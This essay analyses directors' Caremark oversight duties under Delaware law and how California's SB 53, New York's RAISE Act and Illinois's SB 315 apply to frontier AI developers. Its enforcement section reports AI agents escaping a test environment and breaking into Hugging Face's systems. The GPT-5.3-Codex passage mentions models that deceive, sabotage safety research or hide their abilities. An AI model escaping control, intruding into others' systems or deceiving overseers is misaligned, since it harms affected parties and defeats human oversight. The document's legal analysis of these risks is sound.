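# Frontier AI safety laws and directors' duty to oversee legal compliance

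## What directors must oversee under Delaware law

Delaware corporate law requires a company's directors to oversee the company as well as make business decisions. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports to them on matters including whether the company is obeying the law, and they must respond to what the reports show. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that established it. The best-known cases involve banks, food makers, aircraft builders and health care companies, all heavily regulated. Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, faced little regulation of that kind until California passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, Illinois passed SB 315 and the European Union adopted its AI Act. Those statutes place duties on the developer, and their effect on its directors depends on Delaware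 doctrine that judges developed long before, in disputes about payments to doctors and unreported money laundering.

### Suing on the company's behalf

Directors owe their duties to the company. If their neglect costs the company a $50 million fine, the company is the injured party, so the claim belongs to it. But the directors also control whether the company sues, and they rarely choose to sue themselves. A derivative suit lets a shareholder bring the company's claim on its behalf, usually against its directors or officers, and any damages go to the company.

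Such a suit takes a decision away from the board, so courts restrict it. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a shareholder can proceed only by showing either that the board wrongly refused a request to sue or that asking would have been futile because the directors could not have considered the request impartially. In oversight cases, shareholders usually argue futility on the ground that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability and so cannot judge the matter fairly. They must support this argument with specific facts in the complaint itself.

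This is why so many oversight cases end before any witness testifies. The court decides whether the facts alleged in the complaint make the directors' liability likely. Shareholders draw many of those facts from the company's own records, which Delaware law gives them a right to inspect. The records can help either side. In *Stone*, the shareholders obtained the bank's written compliance policy through an inspection request, and the court counted the policy in the directors' favor.

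### The reporting-system claim and the red-flag claim

Caremark International provided health care services, and federal law barred it from paying anyone to refer Medicare or Medicaid patients. But it paid doctors through consulting agreements and research grants, and some of those doctors prescribed its products. After a four-year federal investigation, the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid the government and private insurers a total of about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors to recover the loss. The parties settled, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair to the company.

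The Delaware Court of Chancery approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), largely because the claims against the directors were so weak that the company gave up little by dropping them. Experts had told the board that the company's contracts with doctors were lawful, though open to challenge. The company also had an internal audit plan, a board ethics committee and a guide to these contracts that its lawyers kept revising.

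The lasting part of the opinion is Allen's account of what directors must do when they do not know about wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" against their staff. Allen read that narrowly. He reasoned that directors may assume employees are honest, but cannot supervise a company without information about it. He added that no sensible board could ignore the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines, which raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies that had compliance programs. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure that an adequate reporting system exists. They may judge how detailed it should be, and only a sustained or systematic failure to oversee would show the lack of good faith that liability requires.

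Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone* and divided it into two claims:

- In a **reporting-system claim**, shareholders allege that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up any system for reporting or control.
- In a **red-flag claim**, shareholders allege that a system existed but that the directors consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring the warnings it produced.

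*Stone* shows how hard both claims are to win. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions as federal law requires. Two men had been running a Ponzi scheme through accounts at one of its branches. The federal agency that enforces the reporting rules found that the bank's program "lacked adequate board and management oversight." The shareholders still lost, because they conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and a consultant's report defeated their remaining claim, about the reporting system. The report described an officer in charge of money-laundering compliance, a department of nineteen people under that officer, yearly presentations to the board and quarterly review by a board committee. The directors had clearly made an effort to have a reporting system, even though it failed to bring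 the problem to them.

The court took for granted that directors must oversee compliance with the law AmSouth broke, which was a reporting law, like much of the new AI legislation. But the case also suggests that a large fine, or even a regulator's criticism of the board, may not be enough to make directors pay.

Delaware courts look harder at some risks than at others. Since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, they have expected the board itself to monitor any "mission-critical" risk, one so central to the company's business that a failure there could threaten its ability to operate. Courts later followed *Marchand* in a case about aircraft safety at Boeing. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* observes that Delaware courts have given no precise test for which risks qualify. The clearest examples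 are risks of breaking a law that governs the company's main product.

### Why carelessness is not enough

For both claims, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. Allen defended this high bar in *Caremark* by arguing that capable people would be reluctant to join boards if an employee's crime could easily cost them their savings, and that a demanding test still gives directors a reason to take the work seriously.

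A more technical reason concerns the charter, the founding document that sets a company's basic rules. Directors have two main duties under Delaware law. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in what they honestly believe are the company's interests. Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation statute lets a charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even grossly negligent ones. Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, writes in a 2026 article on AI and directors' duties that Delaware companies routinely adopt such clauses. The statute does not let a charter excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

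Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care. A charter clause could therefore have barred most claims for damages, and Caremark's own directors invoked one. The Delaware Supreme Court later moved oversight into the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who deliberately ignores a known duty cannot honestly believe that this serves the company. As a result, no charter clause can remove shareholders' oversight claims, but shareholders now have to prove something close to deliberate neglect.

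This is a sensible bargain. Shareholders may well agree in advance to bear the cost of directors' honest mistakes, because directors who fear every mistake will take no risks. Shareholders seem to have much less reason to excuse directors who knowingly abandon their duties. A director who reads a compliance report and misjudges it has been careless at worst. A director who learns from it that the company has stopped making legally required filings, and does nothing, faces a much greater risk of liability.

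The same standard applies when a company's product is AI. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal test. Matera is discussing companies that use AI to monitor themselves, where the software may determine which warnings reach the board. The directors' defense then depends on records showing that they asked how well the system worked and checked again when something suggested that it did not. A frontier developer that uses its own models to detect misuse or monitor other models is in the same position.

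Officers, the executives who run the company from day to day, also owe the oversight duty. The Court of Chancery established this in January 2023 in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, a suit against the company's former head of human resources over sexual harassment. An officer's duty generally covers only that officer's own area, and it includes reporting serious warnings upward. But an officer who has credible evidence of lawbreaking elsewhere in the company cannot ignore it because it falls outside that area. As with directors, liability requires bad faith. At an AI developer, the officers most obviously affected are those in charge of safety, security and legal compliance.

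The ruling has had less practical effect than its fame suggests. Five weeks later the same judge dismissed the case, even though the shareholders had stated a valid claim against the officer. The *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) explains that they had no right to bring that claim because they had not first asked the board to sue. They could no longer argue that asking would have been futile, because their claims against the directors had failed.

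### Compliance risk and business risk

Delaware courts enforce directors' oversight duty mainly for compliance risk, which is the risk that the company breaks the law. They normally leave it to directors to manage business risk, which is the risk of loss from lawful commercial choices, such as building a factory that turns out not to be needed.

*Caremark* is slightly ambiguous about whether directors must oversee business performance as well as legal compliance. Allen wanted the reporting system to inform directors about both, but when he discussed liability, he spoke of losses that result from failing to meet legal standards. He was emphatic that courts should not judge the merits of business decisions. Under what lawyers call the business judgment rule, a court asks only whether directors decided in good faith and by a rational process, even if the judge thinks the decision was "stupid"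 or "egregious." Allen wrote that shareholders who want better judgment should elect other directors.

The line exists because companies are meant to take commercial risks but have no license to break the law. Investors expect a company to make bets, and they can protect themselves by holding shares in many companies. A judge looking back at a failed bet will find warnings that seem obvious, and if such warnings were enough for liability, directors would stop betting. In 2009 the Court of Chancery used much the same reasoning to reject oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses. The court said signs of a worsening housing market were signs of business risk and did not show that anyone was acting illegally.

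Lawbreaking gets no such protection, because Delaware grants charters for lawful business only. Directors therefore cannot justify an illegal plan by its profits. In *Stone*, the Delaware Supreme Court repeated several examples of bad faith from an earlier case about Disney, including acting with the intent to violate "applicable positive law." Positive law means binding statutes and regulations, not industry standards, official guidance or a company's own promises.

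The same choice can therefore be a business decision or a decision to break the law, even when the model is equally dangerous. Suppose an AI developer's board learns that thoroughly testing whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon will take six weeks, and that a rival will release a similar model in three. If no law requires the test, releasing the model without it is a business decision, and a court will probably not second-guess it even if the directors chose badly. If a statute does require the test, a board that knowingly skips it has chosen to break the law.

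In the litigation over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, the court left some room for directors to be liable outside positive law in an extreme case. Researchers at the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics cite that litigation and think AI could plausibly present such a case. That is a prediction, and a board's lawyers could reasonably reply that the SolarWinds directors won. For now, shareholders are in a far stronger position if they can point to a statute and not just a danger.

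### Which AI developers Delaware law governs

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are Delaware corporations, by Meson's count, and so are most of the leading American AI developers.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, confirms that it is a Delaware company. OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, were both Delaware companies at the end of 2025. OpenAI had completed a restructuring that October, according to Fortune (2026). The most recent evidence for Meta is indirect but fairly strong. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that union pension funds have sued Meta's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery over a plan for non-voting shares.

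Microsoft has long been the exception. It was a Washington State corporation at the end of 2025, and Washington courts may find Delaware decisions persuasive but need not follow them.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation and now owns xAI, which RTTNews' *DOJ Backs SpaceX In NAACP Pollution Lawsuit Over XAI Data Centers* describes as its AI division. A 2025 Texas statute, Senate Bill 29, lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3 percent of the stock before bringing a derivative suit, as The Texas Lawbook explains. SpaceX has adopted the 3 percent maximum. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* estimates that such a holding is worth roughly $37 billion at a company valuation of $1.25 trillion. Very few investors could therefore bring the suit. California's AI statute can still apply to SpaceX and Microsoft as developers, because other states'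 law decides only their directors' liability to the company.

A company can also move its legal home out of Delaware. Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas with 97 percent of the vote (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). At Meta, holders of about 56 percent of the votes approved a new charter by written consent in October 2026, according to the company's *Schedule 14C* (2026). The same holders could presumably approve a move to another state.

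Concentrated control of this kind also weakens Allen's argument that courts should leave business decisions alone because dissatisfied shareholders can elect other directors. Meta's outside shareholders cannot outvote the controlling holders, and at Anthropic a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. A derivative suit is one of the few ways ordinary investors in either company can hold directors to account.

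Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, as ABC News notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. This balancing duty gives a board more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but does not excuse it from the oversight duty.

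The new AI statutes require developers to write and publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Must directors make sure that the company is actually controlling those risks, or only that it has produced the required documents and filed the required reports?

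## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, brought New York's markedly different approach into line with California's. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill and that the state's House passed it unanimously. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

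### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models," which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, so it can have legal duties before the model is finished.

The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group therefore counts as large, while a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little does not, however capable its model is. California's legislature first planned a $100 million threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase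 among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three statutes define catastrophic risk in the same way. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

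- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers the worst forms of misuse and misalignment but leaves large gaps. It clearly applies if terrorists use a model to design a pathogen, but it probably doesn't if a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, even if 60 patients die, because humans are overseeing the attack. The single-incident rule also excludes harms that build up slowly, such as 60 suicides to which a chatbot contributed in separate conversations.

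The statutes also exclude three kinds of risk by name:

- risk from information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind
- risk from lawful activity of the federal government
- risk from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm

Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could presumably count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

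None of the laws specifies how likely a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material." Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is a catastrophic risk they have to manage. In practice, each developer makes that judgment first, in its framework.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

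1. incorporating national, international and industry-consensus standards
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
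6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. securing the weights of unreleased models, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that the company carries out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models

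The statutes list the subjects a developer's safety plan must cover but let the developer decide what to say about each. According to an early analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these plans, and the enacted text sets none either. It does not specify which tests a developer must run or which results should stop a release. A developer could probably address third-party assessment, for example, by writing that it consults outside evaluators when it considers this useful.

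The framework has legal force because these laws require the company to comply with it. Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a model without a six-week test for biological weapons risk. None of these laws requires that test, but if the company's framework promises it before every release, skipping it violates the framework and therefore the statute. A company's own promises are not normally positive law, but here the legislature has attached a penalty to breaking them.

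Developers therefore have a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. They can also change their promises. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer needs nobody's approval for the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. A board could apparently remove the six-week test from the framework, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later.

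Supporters think this flexibility is worth having. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. This is a convincing reason not to write particular tests into a statute, since they could be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker reason to set no minimum at all, because a legislature could require a developer to test adequately for biological weapons risk without choosing the test.

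### Transparency reports and false statements

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the technical document, often called a system card, that leading developers already publish with new models.

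Deployment means making a model available to third parties. A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, but large developers must still send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

The laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead about whether it is following its framework. The laws excuse a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

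This test is stricter for the company than Delaware law is for its directors. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with nerve agents. Its executives sincerely believe this but have ignored obvious problems in the test results. The company has probably broken the law, because its statement, though honest, was unreasonable. Directors who shared the belief were at worst careless, so shareholders would find it very hard to recover the penalty from them.

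Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally explain what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years.

### Penalties and who can sue

In all three states, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form
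- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required
- fails to comply with its own framework

Most of these breaches concern what the company publishes or reports, though a failure to follow its framework can also involve what it does, such as how it tests a model or guards its weights. A developer that follows its framework, describes it honestly and reports on time owes no penalty under these laws, even if its model contributes to thousands of deaths, but it might well be liable under other laws.

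California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, the amount depends on how severe the violation is. For any company these laws treat as large, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Total penalties could be higher, because the statutes do not explain how to count violations. If a developer's framework promises daily monitoring and the developer skips it for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100.

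Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty provisions apply only to large developers.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over violations. A shareholder therefore cannot enforce the statutes directly. But each law preserves existing rights and remedies under other law, so a shareholder could still bring a derivative suit under Delaware law and use the violation as evidence that the directors failed in their oversight duty.

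### New York's disclosure statement and rulemaking power

The amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. One difference is that California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each of the ten matters. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act, requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. A general statement of principles that satisfies California could therefore fall short in New York. A detailed promise is also easier to break, so New York's wording should make the duty to comply with the framework harder to meet, at least for developers that publish one framework for every state.

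New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company and its offices, major owners and contact persons. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day. The requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because filing does not depend on whether the developer's models are safe.

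The recipient is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the act as needed, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where they would promote safety and transparency. Neither California's law nor Illinois's grants such broad power. The office's rules would be binding law, so a board's compliance duties in New York could grow without another vote of the legislature. The office could readily defend a demand for more information after an incident, but it would probably find it harder to defend a rule that prescribed a particular safety test, because the act's examples of possible additions all concern information.

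### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois takes the same basic approach but adds independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

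The auditor must have relevant technical expertise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require security measures such as review on its own premises.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure requirements. It must describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. A developer that fails to have the audit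 done faces the same penalties as for the other breaches.

The audit tests compliance, not safety, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. An adverse audit could still matter a great deal to directors, because an independent expert would have stated in writing that the company was breaking the law. After publication, the directors could hardly claim they had no way of knowing.

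The act's duties to file a disclosure statement, report incidents and avoid false statements begin in 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins only in 2028, when the audits also start. The delay makes little practical difference to developers that already have a framework under California law.

In a July commentary, Dunne (2026) says the three laws appear coordinated: California requires transparency, New York creates an oversight office and Illinois requires an audit. The laws' shared definitions support this reading. A developer that operates in all three states will probably find it easiest to write one framework that is detailed enough for New York's law and organized enough for an Illinois auditor.

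| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer approaches ten matters | In detail, how it handles the same ten matters | How the developer approaches the same ten matters |
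| Disclosure statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Broad rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |

### Enforcement up to December 2026

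California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The earliest public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in violation of its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026). The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). The dispute illustrates how the law works in practice, because it was about whether OpenAI had kept commitments it had written itself.

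On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much larger case, against OpenAI, under different laws. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, while continuing to monitor the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

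Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions, but mentions none under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

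Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which seems close to what SB 53 prohibits, but he may have chosen other laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court might count many violations. The scale of the harm may also have mattered. The intruding agents accessed five customer datasets, a serious breach but far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

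A common criticism of SB 53 is that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more optimistic. It presents the law as a way to let companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims, though it adds that California still has to decide basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be. The critics are right about routine checking, since SB 53 requires no audits, but the OpenAI subpoena shows that the attorney general can obtain a good deal of information once something has visibly gone wrong.

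New York has been preparing for January. Its new office opened an online registration portal for large frontier developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

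New York may soon go further. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul has suggested requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch." StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on the computing power that AI companies use. A binding limit on computing power would be unlike anything in the current laws, because a developer could not comply just by describing its own approach.

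## The case that catastrophic risk itself becomes a compliance matter

The state laws let a large frontier developer write its own safety plan but require it to follow that plan. On one view, this requirement is enough to turn catastrophic risk from a business risk into a compliance risk, because a company that neglects a safeguard it promised is breaking the law. Its directors would then have to oversee the safeguards as well as the paperwork.

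The argument has six steps:

1. A large frontier developer must comply with its own frontier AI framework.
2. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model.
3. A framework that covers these matters will contain promises definite enough for a court to tell whether the company has kept them.
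4. A developer that breaks such a promise violates the statute and faces a civil penalty.
5. Failing to mitigate a catastrophic risk as promised is therefore unlawful, and not just unwise.
6. Directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee compliance with the laws that govern the company's main product, so they must oversee whether the promised mitigations are really in place.

Step 3 is the easiest to challenge, because the statutes let the developer decide what to promise, and a vague promise is hard to break.

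The wording of the statutes supports the rest of the argument fairly well. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A company can't comply with a protocol for mitigating a risk just by publishing it. Courts also try to give every word of a statute some effect, and the words "implement" and "comply with" would add nothing if publication were enough.

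The legislature's stated purpose is less helpful to this argument. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, but its findings suggest that the legislature hoped developers would take due care and did not think it was requiring them to. The findings say that the legislature intends to create more transparency, "but" that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

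The ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also strengthens the case. It covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework, so a promise left out of the framework can still have legal consequences. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a similar idea under other laws. The introduction to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The lawsuit uses the broken policies to help prove that the assurances were misleading, whereas SB 53 makes it unlawful to break a promise in the framework even if the company never claims to have kept it.

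The other provision preserves duties and remedies under other law. Plaintiffs can use it to answer the defense that the legislature chose a modest penalty as the only consequence of a violation and that Delaware courts should not add another. But it creates no new duty for directors.

### A broken promise and a silent board

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen, it will release the model only with a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests in every product. Tests show that its new model can give such help. The filter works in the company's chatbot, but engineers need two more months to make it work in the version the company sells to other software businesses. Management releases both versions anyway and states in the transparency report that the company has applied every safeguard in the framework.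 The directors see a launch date and a sales forecast but never ask about the filter.

Even if nobody is hurt, the company has broken the law at least twice, by releasing the model without the filter and by saying the filter was in place.

Whether the directors are liable depends largely on why they never asked:

- If the board has no committee, regular report or responsible officer to tell it whether the company is following the framework, shareholders have a strong reporting-system claim.
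- If a compliance officer reports to a board committee every quarter but missed the problem, the directors are in much the same position as AmSouth's, and would probably win.
- If the officer told them that the filter was missing and they let the release stand, shareholders have a red-flag claim.

The penalty in this example might be only $2 million. But if a terrorist used the unfiltered version, the company could lose far more in lawsuits, and shareholders would try to recover that loss from the directors too.

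SB 53 also makes it harder for a board to remain innocently unaware. A developer's framework must cover the internal governance that ensures the company follows it, and some developers give their boards a role in that governance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, executives can accept or reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If a developer includes such a commitment in the framework it must legally follow, a committee that never reviews the decisions itself causes a violation.

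Employees can also bring the problem to the board. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter, except with any director accused in the report. An engineer's report about the missing filter would therefore have reached the board.

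This paper trail interests insurers, who often pay to defend directors and settle claims against them. Sarah Abrams, head of claims at Baleen Specialty, wrote soon after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that records of internal complaints could fuel suits alleging Caremark-style oversight failures. She also expects shareholders to compare what a developer published with what its board knew. She predicts that shareholders will sue, not that they will win, but even a failed suit can cost an insurer a great deal. Her prediction rests more on the disclosures and complaints that SB 53 will generate than on the duty to comply with the framework.

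Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, has focused more on that duty. He has twice questioned whether OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments, though he criticized the company and not its directors.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first of those occasions was the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it rated the model "High" under the Preparedness Framework as a precaution. It also limited access to the most advanced capabilities and added automated monitoring and other protections.

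The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law, thought this was not enough. It said the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI considered the extra safeguards necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

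OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, while Calvin thought the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

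The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public ruling or penalty appears to have followed.

The dispute gives the argument some support. OpenAI's defense was that it had complied with SB 53, and it does not seem to have argued that SB 53 did not cover safeguards against a misbehaving model. Both sides therefore treated a question about misalignment as one about legal compliance.

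But the dispute also shows why step 3 is weak. To find a violation, a court would have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence meant, and perhaps whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure reliably. A shareholder suing the directors would have had an even harder task, because OpenAI's directors, like Caremark's, could have relied on what experts told them unless someone had warned them that the company's reading of the sentence was a pretext.

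The problem goes beyond one sentence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment.

### OpenAI's separate legal framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and made it the company's official framework under SB 53. OpenAI's announcement (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach but includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements." A shareholder who relies on a promise in the Preparedness Framework must therefore now show that the promise is also part of the SB 53 framework. The new document says that the two together describe OpenAI's practices, but a court might well find that insufficient to make all of the older document binding.

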